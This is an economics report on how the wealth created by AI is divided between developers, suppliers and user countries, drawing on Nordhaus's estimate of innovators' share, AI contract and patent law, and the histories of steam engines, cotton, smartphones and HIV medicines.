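# Who Owns the Wealth That AI Creates, and How It Could Reach Other Countries

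## Who owns the value of a new technology at first?

A general-purpose technology is one that firms and households use across most of the economy and that keeps improving for decades after it appears. Steam power and electricity are examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) has both features. The same model can draft a contract, write software and read a medical scan, and better models arrive every few months. A few companies, called developers in this report, train the most capable models and sell access to them. A developer's home country is where it is based and pays most of its tax. User countries, which include almost every country, are those whose people and firms use AI from abroad.

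How much AI enriches the user countries depends on how much of its value reaches them from abroad, as money or as cheaper goods and services. The first owners of that value decide what happens to it, within limits that competitors and governments set.

### What there is to divide

Suppose that every workshop in a trade makes a certain part for $10 and, because they compete, sells it for $10. One of them finds a way to make it for $6. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, used a case of this shape to define the terms that economists need here. The social surplus of the invention is its total value to everyone, minus the cost of producing it. In the workshop's case that comes to $4 on each part, plus a smaller gain on the extra parts people buy once the price falls. If the workshop now charges $7, buyers keep $3 of the $4. That is consumer surplus,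 the value users keep because they pay less than the thing is worth to them. The workshop keeps $1, or a quarter, and this fraction is the appropriability of the invention. In Nordhaus's notation, with C₀ for the old cost, C₁ for the new cost and α for appropriability, the new price is

P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

The price stays at $10 if the inventor keeps the whole gain (α = 1) and drops to $6 if buyers get all of it (α = 0).

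Nordhaus also derived a rule of thumb for small improvements, in which the inventor's yearly profit is roughly α times the percentage improvement times the industry's yearly sales. If α is a quarter, a 5 percent improvement in an industry with $1 billion in yearly sales brings in about $12.5 million a year. A general-purpose technology improves many industries at once, so even a small share of the value can make a very large fortune.

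Part of the workshop's $1 may only compensate for the money and risk that went into the research. The rest is rent, which is profit that lasts only as long as others cannot easily compete. Rents usually shrink as patents expire, rivals imitate and better products appear. Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States after 1948 kept about 2.2 percent of the total gain from their innovations.

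### The people behind the word "inventor"

Discussions of what "inventors" earn treat several groups with quite different rights as one. The researchers who design a model are entitled to wages and often to some shares. Their employment contracts usually transfer their inventions to the company, so a researcher can be named on a patent without earning anything more from it.

The company owns the model and can protect it through patents, copyright and trade secrecy. A patent lets the company stop others from using an invention for about twenty years, in exchange for publishing how it works. Patents are national, so one held only in the United States does not stop anyone in Nairobi from using the method. Copyright covers the company's code. Trade secrecy covers whatever the company keeps confidential, such as its training methods and the model's parameters. It has no expiry date, but it does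 not protect against a rival who works out the same thing independently. AI companies and their rivals use patents heavily. In its annual survey, the patent-data firm IFI CLAIMS counted more than 100,000 AI patent grants worldwide for the first time (Esfandiari, 2026, *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*), though this count does not measure what the patents earn.

Shareholders own what remains after the company has paid everyone else. In a fast-growing developer, that can be most of the value, but outsiders cannot always buy shares. According to OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page, all of the company's equity is subject to transfer restrictions.

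Suppliers also take a share of the value. Chipmakers collect theirs through the price of chips, which their patents and trade secrets help keep high. Cloud companies, which own the data centres, collect theirs through contracts for computing time. Suppliers of training data have the weakest position. A publisher that has signed a licence receives a fee, and European law may lead to more such licences, because the EU's AI Act obliges developers to publish summaries of their training data, which pushes them toward licensed material (Mills 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). But most people whose writing trained the models have no contract. Whether they have a moral claim is a separate question.

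### Who owns what an AI system produces

Between the developer and the customer, the customer owns what an AI model produces. Under the Services Agreement that OpenAI offers to businesses, the customer "owns all Output", and OpenAI transfers to the customer its "right, title, and interest, if any". The agreement dates from May 2025, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the contract, showed the same clause in August 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain an almost identical transfer, which Anthropic also makes to individual consumers. There are minor exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, exclude ChatGPT's spoken replies from the transfer and limit them to non-commercial use. Material that ChatGPT fetches from another company's app belongs to neither OpenAI nor the user.

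The words "if any" matter because a company can only transfer rights that exist. In the United States, a work made by a machine alone has no copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged that rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and lost. Mills reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. A work with a real human contribution can still qualify in part. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the US Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement, which were a person's work, but not the AI-generated images.

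Ownership by contract therefore gives the customer only a promise that the developer will not claim the output. Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024) explains that someone else may generate the same thing, and that without copyright a business cannot stop them. OpenAI warns customers in its agreement that other users may receive similar content.

Patent law is just as firm that machines can't be inventors. Thaler also named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of two products, a design for food storage and a flashing light for emergencies (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*). Baker McKenzie's *Do AIs Dream of Being an Inventor* lists twelve jurisdictions that rejected his applications, including the United States, Japan, Germany, Canada and Saudi Arabia. South Africa registered one, but without examination (Suzuki 2025, *DABUS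 Case in Japan*). The law firm Brooks Kushman (2026) concludes that courts and patent offices now largely agree that only humans can be inventors.

A person who invents something with an AI's help can still patent it. In USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US patent office treats AI like laboratory equipment. A human must have conceived the invention, meaning that the person had "a specific, settled idea" of the solution and more than a general goal. The guidance does not bind the courts, however, and judges have yet to rule on its approach. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the US law firm Nixon Peabody, compares two examples. A researcher who supplies gene data from patients with one cancer and asks for genes that meet set conditions has a fair case for having conceived the result, but one who asks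 for any possible therapy in a mass of cancer data needs to show creative selection or testing afterwards. According to the report, a single patent claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent.

In doubtful cases, Nixon Peabody advises companies to consider keeping the technology secret. The human-inventor rule could therefore speed or slow the spread of AI-made inventions to user countries. Anyone can copy an AI-made invention that becomes public without a patent, but one kept secret may spread more slowly than a patented one, because a patent owner has to publish the invention. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

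### Why developers charge for access

Developers let customers own the output but keep the model themselves. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's terms dated 1 January 2026 give the customer "only a limited right to use the Services". OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to reverse engineer the service or use it to train competing models. Both can charge by usage. OpenAI can change its list prices with fourteen days' notice, and Anthropic with thirty.

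Selling access makes sense for the developer because access is easy to meter and cut off. To claim a share of what each customer makes, the developer would have to find out what every customer made and how much the AI contributed, and customers would prefer a rival that didn't require this information. In many cases, the developer would also be claiming a share of something nobody can legally own. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives up most of its control over access because others can run the model without paying for each use.

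However, these contracts do not stop a developer from using its own model for drug design or software and keeping the results. This could become important, because the developer would then earn money from the products themselves, and outsiders could learn little about its profits from the price of access.

### Where a Kenyan firm's $20 goes

Take an invented case. A firm in Kenya uses an AI service that is worth $100 to it, in the sense that it would pay up to $100 before giving it up. It pays $20. The other $80 is consumer surplus, and it stays in Kenya, with the firm or with the firm's own customers if competition forces it to cut prices. (If the $100 is mostly a bookkeeper's wages saved, the country as a whole gains less than the firm does.)

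The $20 goes to a developer in the United States. The developer pays $11 of it to an American cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays $5 of that to an American chipmaker, whose chips come from a contract factory in Taiwan. The developer, cloud company and chipmaker make a combined profit of $8, which the US government taxes at 25 percent. All these figures are made up for illustration.

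| Who ends up with the money | Amount | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff and running costs | $5.00 | United States |
| Cloud company's electricity, buildings and staff | $4.00 | United States |
| Chipmaker's design staff | $1.00 | United States |
| Chipmaker's contract factory | $2.00 | Taiwan |
| Tax authorities | $2.00 | United States |
| Shareholders of the three companies | $4.50 | United States |
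| Shareholders of the three companies | $1.50 | Other countries |
| Total | $20.00 | |

None of the $20 stays in Kenya. If investors need $3 of the $8 profit to cover their outlay and risk, the remaining $5 is rent. The service then costs $15 to provide, the social surplus is $85, and the three companies together capture about 6 percent of it. At a price of $60, with the same technology and costs, they would capture 53 percent, and Kenya would keep $40 instead of $80.

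Kenya could try to tax the payment as it leaves the country. Many countries do this with a withholding tax, which the buyer deducts from the bill and pays to its own government. But OpenAI and Anthropic both require the customer to increase the payment so that the developer still receives the full invoice. At an invented rate of 10 percent, a $20 invoice would cost the Kenyan firm $22.22, of which $2.22 would go to the Kenyan treasury. The tax would therefore move money from the Kenyan firm to the Kenyan government and take none from the developer. A tax treaty may lower the rate, and a large customer may negotiate better terms. A small firm on Anthropic's standard terms contracts with the American parent company under Californian law, with arbitration in San Francisco.

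Value can spread from this first division by five routes. Lower prices and copying change what the Kenyan firm pays. In this example, the firm pays $40 less at a price of $20 than at a price of $60. Taxation, gifts and shared ownership mostly divide the profit after the firm has paid, which is about $8 here. Those three routes matter more where developers can keep prices high, because the profit is larger.

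- Lower prices: a rival offers an equally good service for $12, the developer has to match it, and the Kenyan firm keeps $88.
- Copying: a company in Kenya runs an open-weight model, or builds its own from published methods. The bill shrinks toward the cost of chips, electricity and staff, and some of that spending is local.
- Taxation: a government takes part of the profit, or of the fee. Kenyans gain if the government is their own and the cost does not come back to them in the price, or if a foreign government passes the money on.
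- Gifts: the developer or its shareholders give away money or free access, either when they choose to or because they made a binding promise earlier.
- Shared ownership: Kenyans, or a fund that acts for them, hold shares in the three companies and receive part of the $6 that goes to shareholders.

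## How much of an innovation's value do innovators keep?

In the hypothetical Kenyan case, the three companies captured about 6 percent of the social surplus at one price and 53 percent at another. Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured 2.2 percent in practice between 1948 and 2001. His study covers the US economy except for farming, which he left out because land makes up so much of its capital. People still cite his estimate in debates about innovation policy, though it depends on several assumptions.

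### What Nordhaus measured

Nordhaus wanted to measure the rents from innovation, which are the profits beyond a normal return for the money invested in the research and the risk taken. He called them Schumpeterian profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

No official statistic records such profits, so Nordhaus inferred them from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. He measured innovation by growth in multifactor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. He measured profitability by property owners' income as a share of total costs. This share should be higher when productivity is growing fast if innovators keep much of the value they create, but should hardly change if nearly all of it goes to customers.

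It moved a little. In one of his eight versions of the calculation, an extra percentage point of yearly productivity growth went with a margin about 0.39 points higher. The margin in any year also includes profits from earlier innovations, so he needed to know how long those profits last. Suppose that costs fall at a rate h each year, that innovators at first keep a fraction α of each saving, and that this fraction then shrinks at a rate λ a year as rivals copy. The margin μ settles at

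μ = αh / (λ − h)

When productivity grows slowly, the margin is close to αh/λ, so an extra point of growth raises it by about α/λ points. With λ at 20 percent, a rise of 0.39 points implies an α of 7.8 percent. The eight versions gave values of α between 5.9 and 10.4 percent, and Nordhaus took 7 percent as his central estimate.

The 20 percent decay rate is his assumption. He chose it because it fits data on how long owners keep paying to renew their patents. Published estimates at the time ranged from 10 to 25 percent. He tried to estimate the rate from his own data, but gave up when he got negative rates, which make no sense.

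### From 7 percent to 2.2 percent

The innovator's share is 7 percent in the first year. Nordhaus calculated the share over an innovation's whole life by comparing present values, in which a dollar received later is worth less than a dollar today. He used a discount rate r of 10 percent a year and assumed the economy grows at a rate g of 3 percent.

Take an innovation that saves the economy $1 in its first year. The saving grows with the economy and never ends, because later inventions build on it. Its present value to everyone is 1/(r − g), or 1/0.07, which is $14.29. The innovator starts with 7 cents a year, and this income grows by 3 percent but also decays by 20 percent. Its present value is α/(r − g + λ), or 0.07/0.27, which is 26 cents. Dividing the second by the first gives

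innovator's share = α × (r − g) / (r − g + λ) = 0.07 × 0.07 / 0.27 = 1.8 percent

This is a little below the published 2.2 percent. Rounding may explain the difference, since the eight estimates of α average 8.3 percent, which gives 2.2 percent. Nordhaus gave a range of 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Change | Innovator's share of the present value |
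|---|---|
| None (α 7%, λ 20%, g 3%, r 10%) | 1.8% |
| Decay of 40% a year | 1.0% |
| Decay of 10% a year | 2.9% |
| Decay of 5% a year | 4.1% |
| No decay | 7.0% |
| First-year share of 50% | 13.0% |
| First-year share of 100% | 25.9% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 0.6% |
| No economic growth | 2.3% |

A lower discount rate reduces the innovator's share because it gives more weight to the distant future, when the public still benefits but the innovator no longer profits.

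Slower decay of profits would help a future innovator, but it would not mean that past innovators kept more than Nordhaus thought. His data put total innovation profit at a little over half a percent of output, so if profits lasted longer than he assumed, innovators must have started with a smaller share of the value they created. At a decay rate of 10 percent, his estimates of that initial share, α, average 3.6 percent, and the lifetime share falls to about 1.5 percent.

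### The warning from the dot-com boom

Nordhaus used his estimate to test the share prices of the late 1990s, when investors paid very high prices for computer, software and communications companies. He supposed that this "new economy" made up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy and that its productivity had begun to grow by 15 percent a year. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the study's publisher, NBER, puts the earlier rate at 5 percent. The sector would then add about $75 billion of social surplus each year. If its companies could keep 90 percent of that, with little decay, their value would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7 percent, their value would rise by $410 billion.

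The study gives inconsistent figures for the first case, 90 percent in its main text and half in a footnote listing the assumptions. Both are far above anything Nordhaus found in the historical record. He also saw reasons why internet companies might keep less than the average, since rivals could enter easily and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Imitating an encyclopaedia once took many scholars, but by 2004 readers could get one free online. Official figures for three new-economy industries showed a combined loss of $8 billion in 2000, at the height of the boom. In a follow-up, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus named the investors' mistake the alchemist fallacy. The name suggests an alchemist who learns to make gold and forgets that gold will then be cheap.

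*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) applies a similar test to AI. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If investors want a 15 percent annual return and a quarter of revenue becomes free cash, the two companies together would need $2.79 trillion in yearly revenue after ten years to justify those prices. With a 10 percent return and a 40 percent cash margin, they would need $733 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash that arrives after year ten, so buyers of the shares are betting on slow decay as well as fast growth. Peterson leaves open whether they are right.

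### Reasons to doubt the 2.2 percent

Nordhaus averaged over the whole nonfarm economy, and some innovators, such as drugmakers with their strong patents, keep a much larger share than the average. *What Proportion of the Total Value Generated by New Drugs Accrues to Manufacturers?* (Campbell, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies. In the 15 that valued health by what people would pay for it, manufacturers kept 16.9 percent of the value on average. The average rose to 42.8 percent with estimates that also counted what a health system gives up elsewhere to pay for the drug. Both figures are probably too high, because the studies left out benefits beyond patients' health and healthcare costs. Two of the reviewers work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry group with an interest in that conclusion, but the studies did omit those benefits.

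Success is also uneven among firms. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin, 2025) found that the most novel inventions create the most value but rarely succeed, so the value stays concentrated in a few industries, regions and firms. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the think tank ITIF, adds that profits from successes have to cover the losses from failures. A $1 billion project with a one-in-ten chance of success needs a payoff of more than $10 billion, and only 13.8 percent of drugs that enter clinical trials win US approval. This is a good reason not to judge an industry by its most profitable product, but it does little to change Nordhaus's average, because economy-wide profits already include failed firms' losses.

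Productivity is a rough measure of what innovators create. Part of its growth comes from knowledge that nobody owns, such as better weather forecasts, so innovators probably keep more than 2.2 percent of the value of their own inventions. However, price statistics often miss the full value of new products, so the true surplus is larger than measured and the innovators' share of it is smaller. Nordhaus got almost the same α when he used output per hour instead of multifactor productivity, but this does not remove either problem.

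His method could also miss steady rents. If a company earned the same monopoly profit every year for decades, its margin would not rise and fall with productivity growth, so the calculation would treat that profit as part of the ordinary level of profit.

Nordhaus acknowledged that spillovers between countries add further uncertainty to his result. He compared American profits with American productivity, but American inventions also raise output abroad, and foreign inventions raise output in the United States. The effect abroad could be large. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States captures only about half of the productivity benefits of its own public nondefence research.

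### Later estimates

Most later work has compared the social return on research with the private return, and it counts normal returns, which Nordhaus left out. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagined that the United States stopped innovating for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. The country would save a year's spending on research and development (R&D), about 2.7 percent of output. It would also reach every later level of productivity a year late, which would leave it about 1.8 percent poorer in each future year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the benefit of each dollar of research is

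(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = $13.30

Jones and Summers then looked for reasons this might be wrong. If research takes ten years to produce benefits, the benefit drops to $8.10. If new ideas are useless without new machines, including the cost of the machines lowers it to between $4.00 and $5.30. Correcting official inflation figures, which understate improvements in products, can raise it to more than $20. They settled on about $5 as a conservative estimate and thought $10 or even $20 was plausible.

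By these figures, an innovator that only recovered its research costs plus a normal return would keep roughly $1 of every $5 to $20 of benefit, or 5 to 20 percent, and would earn no Schumpeterian profit. Innovators' total income from their inventions is therefore probably several times Nordhaus's 2.2 percent, although much of it pays for the research.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, used data on 1,985 US firms to estimate the return on one more dollar of research. They separated two effects that a firm's research has on others. Firms working on similar technologies learn from it, while firms selling similar products lose customers. The social return was 58 percent a year and the private return was 14 percent. In a related paper, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, they reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen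 to four from about three.

The newest re-estimate, Okumura's *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026), finds a wider gap between social and private returns. Okumura argues that earlier work overstated how much innovators gain by taking business from rivals. A firm that has already chosen its most profitable price gains almost nothing from a few extra sales, because it has to lower its price to win them. With that correction, the social return for patenting US firms is 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 times under the older accounting for the same economy. Okumura relies on an earlier estimate of how much firms learn from one another, so an error in that estimate would also affect these results.

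The table turns the ratios into shares. They are not strictly comparable, because each source counts something different as the innovator's part.

| Source | What counts as the innovator's part | Share of the social value |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Profit above a normal return | 2.2% |
| Jones and Summers | Research costs with a normal return, and nothing more | 5–20% |
| Okumura | Private return on extra research | about 16% |
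| Lucking and colleagues | Private return on extra research | about 24% |
| Campbell and colleagues | Drugmakers' net revenue | 16.9% or 42.8% |

None of these estimates shows innovators keeping most of the value. The 2.2 percent figure is reasonable for excess profit across a whole economy, but it is a poor guide to how much a successful company with strong protection can keep.

### What AI developers would need to keep far more

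If profits decay by 20 percent a year, even an innovator that takes the entire gain in the first year keeps only 26 percent of the total. To keep half, a developer would need about 90 percent of the gain at the start and a decay rate below 6 percent, which would leave it with half of its initial share after twelve years.

Early measurements of AI suggest much faster decay. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied a marketplace where customers can switch models easily. A leading model version lost 96 percent of its share of revenue in a year, and a developer's lead in capability shrank at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year, compared with Nordhaus's 0.2. At a rate of 0.6, a developer that started with half of the surplus would keep about 5 percent of the surplus. However, profits need not shrink with the technical lead. When a developer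 jumped ahead, its extra revenue did not measurably decay within a year.

A developer might keep its profits for longer if its models did much of the research for their successors and rivals could not catch up. It might also take royalties or ownership stakes in the drugs and materials that its models help to invent, rather than rely on fees for access, an option that Peterson discusses. Patents would then protect part of its income. Nordhaus's point about cheap copying applies less to AI than to an encyclopaedia, as long as developers keep their best models on their own servers.

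Profits could also arrive late. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an AI monopoly whose rents are small when firms begin to adopt the technology. At that stage, even taxing all of the rents away could not make up for the wages that workers lose. The rents become large enough to do so only when AI is much more productive.

If developers kept a larger share, everyone else would not necessarily be worse off. *Firm markups and the economic value of innovation* (Martin, Solorzano Mosquera and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 16,000 European and American firms with patents. Innovations by firms with high markups, meaning prices far above cost, were worth more to those firms and produced more useful knowledge for others. The comparison did not include customers, who pay the markups.

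Developers could become extremely rich without keeping an unusually large share. If AI added 10 percent to gross world product (the combined yearly output of all countries, roughly $120 trillion), the extra output would have a present value of about $171 trillion at Nordhaus's discount and growth rates. Innovators who kept 2.2 percent of that would own $3.8 trillion, about twice the combined valuation of OpenAI and Anthropic in their 2026 funding rounds. If AI added only 1 percent, the two companies' owners would need to keep nearly 11 percent of the gain to justify those valuations, before chipmakers and cloud companies took anything. In the first case, $3.8 trillion would be a large sum to tax or give away, but the other $167 trillion would go to users, wherever they could buy AI and its products at competitive prices.

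## How did the gains from earlier technologies reach other countries?

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent estimate leaves out users abroad. People in other countries gain nothing from a technology until they can buy it, copy it or buy goods made with it, and some may lose their work when it arrives. Steam engines, machine-made cotton, smartphones and HIV medicines reached other countries in different ways.

| | Watt's steam engine | Machine-made cotton | Apple's iPhone | HIV medicines |
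|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned it | Boulton and Watt | Richard Arkwright and a few others, then any British mill owner | Apple and the makers of key parts | Drug companies, some under licence from universities |
| How the owners earned money | A third of the fuel saved | Licences at first, then profit on yarn and cloth | A margin on each phone | High prices under patent |
| What ended the rent | The patent expired in 1800 | Arkwright lost his patent in 1785 and mills competed | Nothing so far | Indian generics, though mainly in poor countries |
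| How long foreigners waited | A few years in France, often a century elsewhere | Hardly at all for cloth; about 20 years for machines in the United States and over 80 in Bombay | About two years in China | About five years for a low price, nearly ten for wide treatment |
| Who abroad gained or lost | French engine builders gained | Buyers of cloth gained; Indian spinners and many weavers lost | Users and suppliers gained; Nokia lost | Patients gained, but millions died first |

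### Steam: a third of the coal

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in the far southwest of England, flooded constantly. In the eighteenth century their owners pumped out the water with Newcomen engines, which wasted coal because the cylinder had to heat up and cool down at every stroke. Coal was expensive in Cornwall because it came by sea from Wales. James Watt reduced the waste by condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. He patented the idea in 1769, and Parliament later extended the patent to 1800.

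Watt and his partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, supplied drawings, advice and a few parts for each engine, and the mine paid for the engine itself. According to Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), the partners then collected a third of the value of the fuel that the mine saved.

Engineers rated an engine by its "duty", the pounds of water it could lift one foot on a bushel of coal. Pole gives the old engines a duty of about 7.04 million, and Watt's design eventually reached 26 million. A large engine of the old type burned about £3,000 worth of coal a year. The calculation for a mine that replaced one is as follows.

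Coal for the same work = £3,000 × 7.04 / 26 = £812

Saving = £3,000 − £812 = £2,188

Royalty = £2,188 / 3 = £729

The mine kept the other £1,459 and had to pay for the new engine out of that. Actual payments were of similar size. Pole reports that the Chacewater mine paid £1,000 a year, based on the agent's memory of handing over £83 6s 8d every month. If that was the usual third of the savings, the mine was saving about £3,000 a year.

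A mine that installed its engine in 1777 paid a third of its saving for 23 years and nothing afterwards. At the discount and growth rates in Nordhaus's study, those payments come to about 27 percent of the saving's present value. That is a very large share, even though the partners' own costs have not been deducted.

The mine owners had reason to complain that the contract's comparison ignored the improvements of another engineer, John Smeaton, who had already raised the duty of the Newcomen engine to about 10 million. A Smeaton engine would have done the same work for £2,112 of coal. Watt's engine saved only £1,300 compared with Smeaton's, so the £729 royalty took 56 percent of the gain.

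Measuring the saving was also difficult, and an AI developer that wanted a share of its customers' gains would have the same problem. *Engine Dues*, a reconstruction of Watt's method, describes how he measured the coal that three Newcomen engines burned at one mine and used this to calculate what a Newcomen engine would have burned at another. A counter recorded the strokes of the engine actually installed there. Cornish mine owners never fully accepted the method, and the partners moved to simpler formulas and eventually to fixed yearly sums.

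Boulton and Watt's relations with the Cornish mines got worse. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how the firm refused to license its invention to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve it, and how some mines installed pirate engines. The courts upheld the patent in 1799. It expired a year later, and Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from the firm.

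Watt had reportedly said of one engine that no further improvement could be expected. But in 1811 the mine managers began to publish monthly figures on every engine's performance, and soon afterwards Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine and left it unpatented for anyone to copy. Between 1821 and 1844 the average duty rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the best engines passed 100 million. Nuvolari concludes that Watt's broad patent held back innovation. He is probably right about the 1780s and 1790s, but the patent's expiry was not enough by itself. The mines let their engines deteriorate for a decade afterwards, and progress resumed only when engineers began to share what they knew. The Cornish record doesn't show whether Watt would have developed his engine without the prospect of a patent.

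The partners earned much less abroad. In 1778 they obtained an exclusive privilege in France, on condition that experts from the Royal Academy of Science confirmed in a trial that the engine was superior. *Obtaining a Royal Privilege in France for the Watt Engine, 1776-1786* recounts that the trial never took place and that the Périer brothers, two former allies, sold copies. French buyers therefore got the engine within a few years and owed the partners nothing. It helped that France had people who could build and run such machines. An English steam engine was working near Paris by about 1726, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour*. Most countries had neither the engineers to copy the engine nor the mines to make it worth copying.

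### Cotton: cheap cloth and idle spinners

Several people invented the machines that spun cotton, and most of them earned little. James Hargreaves sold some of his spinning jennies before he patented the design, so he could not enforce the patent. Samuel Crompton never patented his spinning mule of 1779, but Parliament eventually gave him £5,000. Richard Arkwright became rich from licences and his own mills, but he lost his patent in court in 1785. After that anyone in Britain could build the machines, and hundreds of mill owners did.

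The British government tried to keep its cotton-spinning technology from reaching other countries. It banned the export of cotton machinery from 1774 to 1843, and older laws forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824. People evaded both bans. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt Arkwright's machines in Rhode Island from memory. The United States had investors and mechanics who could use what he knew, and Americans were spinning cotton by machine about twenty years after Arkwright's first patent.

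Cloth and yarn faced no such ban, and mill owners competed hard to sell them. A pound of fine cotton yarn cost 38 shillings in 1786 and less than 7 shillings in 1807. By the middle of the nineteenth century Britain exported more than half of its cotton output, so much of the benefit of its machines went to foreign buyers, though nobody in Britain intended this. British export prices fell relative to import prices, so a bale of British cloth bought less foreign sugar or grain than before.

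India received the cheap cloth but lost much of its textile industry. It had been the world's leading exporter of cotton textiles, and Britain had protected its own producers by banning printed Indian cloth in the early eighteenth century. Under British rule, India could not protect its producers in the same way, and British goods came in at low duties. Hand spinners, most of them women working at home, could not compete with machine-made yarn. Handloom weavers did better because they could use the cheap imported yarn, but many lost their customers too. By the 1880s, imports supplied more than half the cloth Indians bought.

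Whether a place gained overall depended on whether its spinners found other work and how much it paid. In a hypothetical village, buyers spend 100 rupees a year on cloth, of which 50 goes to local spinners. Imported yarn lowers the bill to 60. Buyers gain 40 rupees and the spinners lose 50, so the village is 10 rupees worse off if the spinners find no other work. If they find work that pays 20, it is 10 rupees better off. Historians disagree about how many Indians found other work. They also disagree about how much of the decline British machines caused, because political disorder and expensive food had already hurt Indian textile exports in the eighteenth century.

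Bombay's first cotton mill started spinning in 1856, with machinery from Lancashire. Indians had been able to buy machine-made cloth for decades, but Indian investors did not begin producing it in India on a lasting scale until then, more than eighty years after Arkwright's first spinning patent.

### Smartphones: $4 for assembly

Kenneth Kraemer, Greg Linden and Jason Dedrick studied who earns what from Apple's products. They began with the $299 video iPod, a music player with a supply chain similar to that of the later iPhone. They listed its parts, estimated each part's cost and its maker's gross profit, and credited that profit to the country where the maker had its headquarters. Linden, Kraemer and Dedrick (2007) found in *Who Captures Value in a Global Innovation System?* that the hard drive, from the Japanese company Toshiba, was by far the most expensive part at about $73. Dedrick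 (2012) divided the retail price as shown here. The dollar amounts are calculated from his rounded percentages, so they do not quite add up to $299.

| Who received it | Share of the price | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 25% | $75 |
| Distributors and shops | 25% | $75 |
| Japanese suppliers' profit | 9% | $27 |
| Other American companies' profit | 2% | $6 |
| Korean suppliers' profit | 1% | $3 |
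| Taiwanese suppliers' profit | 1% | $3 |
| Direct labour and inputs that the researchers could not trace further | 36% | $108 |

Assembly and testing in China accounted for only $3.86 of the iPod's $144.56 factory cost. Counting the finished iPod as a Chinese export in trade statistics would therefore attribute to China about 37 times the value of the assembly work.

The iPhone gave Apple an even larger share. Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick repeated the analysis for the 2010 iPhone 4 in *Capturing Value in Global Networks*, and put Apple's profit at about 58 percent of the sales price and Chinese labour at less than 2 percent. *Intangible assets and value capture in global value chains* (Dedrick and Kraemer, 2017) found that Apple was capturing most of the profit in the whole smartphone industry.

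A popular new product does not always enrich its maker like this. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden found in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?* that notebook computer makers kept a more modest share, even though notebooks used many of the same kinds of parts. They attributed the difference partly to bargaining power and to Apple's role in integrating the whole system. Apple designs the device and its software together, so suppliers compete for its orders. A notebook maker has to buy its processor and operating system from much stronger companies and sell a machine much like its rivals'.

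These figures overstate Apple's gain and understate the gain abroad. Gross profit has to pay for research, design and marketing, so not all of it is rent. The studies also divide only the phone's price, which leaves out what buyers gain. Someone in Brazil who would have paid $900 for a $549 phone gains $351. The assembly fee also does not include what Chinese companies learned. Some of them later designed their own phones, using Google's free Android software and the same network of suppliers, and now sell cheap smartphones across Asia and Africa.

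Most people in poor countries therefore got a smartphone while Apple kept its rent. Rivals made similar phones for much less, and Apple kept the customers who would pay more. Nokia, the Finnish company that had led the market before the iPhone, was among the companies that lost out.

### HIV medicines: from $10,000 to $350

Combinations of three drugs made HIV treatable from 1996, at a cost of at least $10,000 per patient a year. Drug companies owned the patents or sold the drugs under licence, as Bristol-Myers Squibb did with stavudine, on which Yale University held a patent.

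The drugs were much cheaper to make than to buy. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. Cipla could do this because since the early 1970s India had granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, and Indian companies had spent those decades learning to make the same drugs by other methods.

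Countries also needed the legal freedom to import generics. After South Africa passed a law in 1997 allowing cheaper drug imports, 39 drug companies sued the government. They dropped the case in April 2001, after protests around the world. That November, the members of the World Trade Organization declared in Doha that its patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health.

Treating a million people for a year would have cost $10 billion at the old price and $350 million at Cipla's. But $350 a year per person was still many times what poor African governments spent on health, and in 2002 only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment. The number of people treated grew into the millions after donors created the Global Fund in 2002 and the United States started its own programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. In the meantime, AIDS killed around two million people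 a year worldwide.

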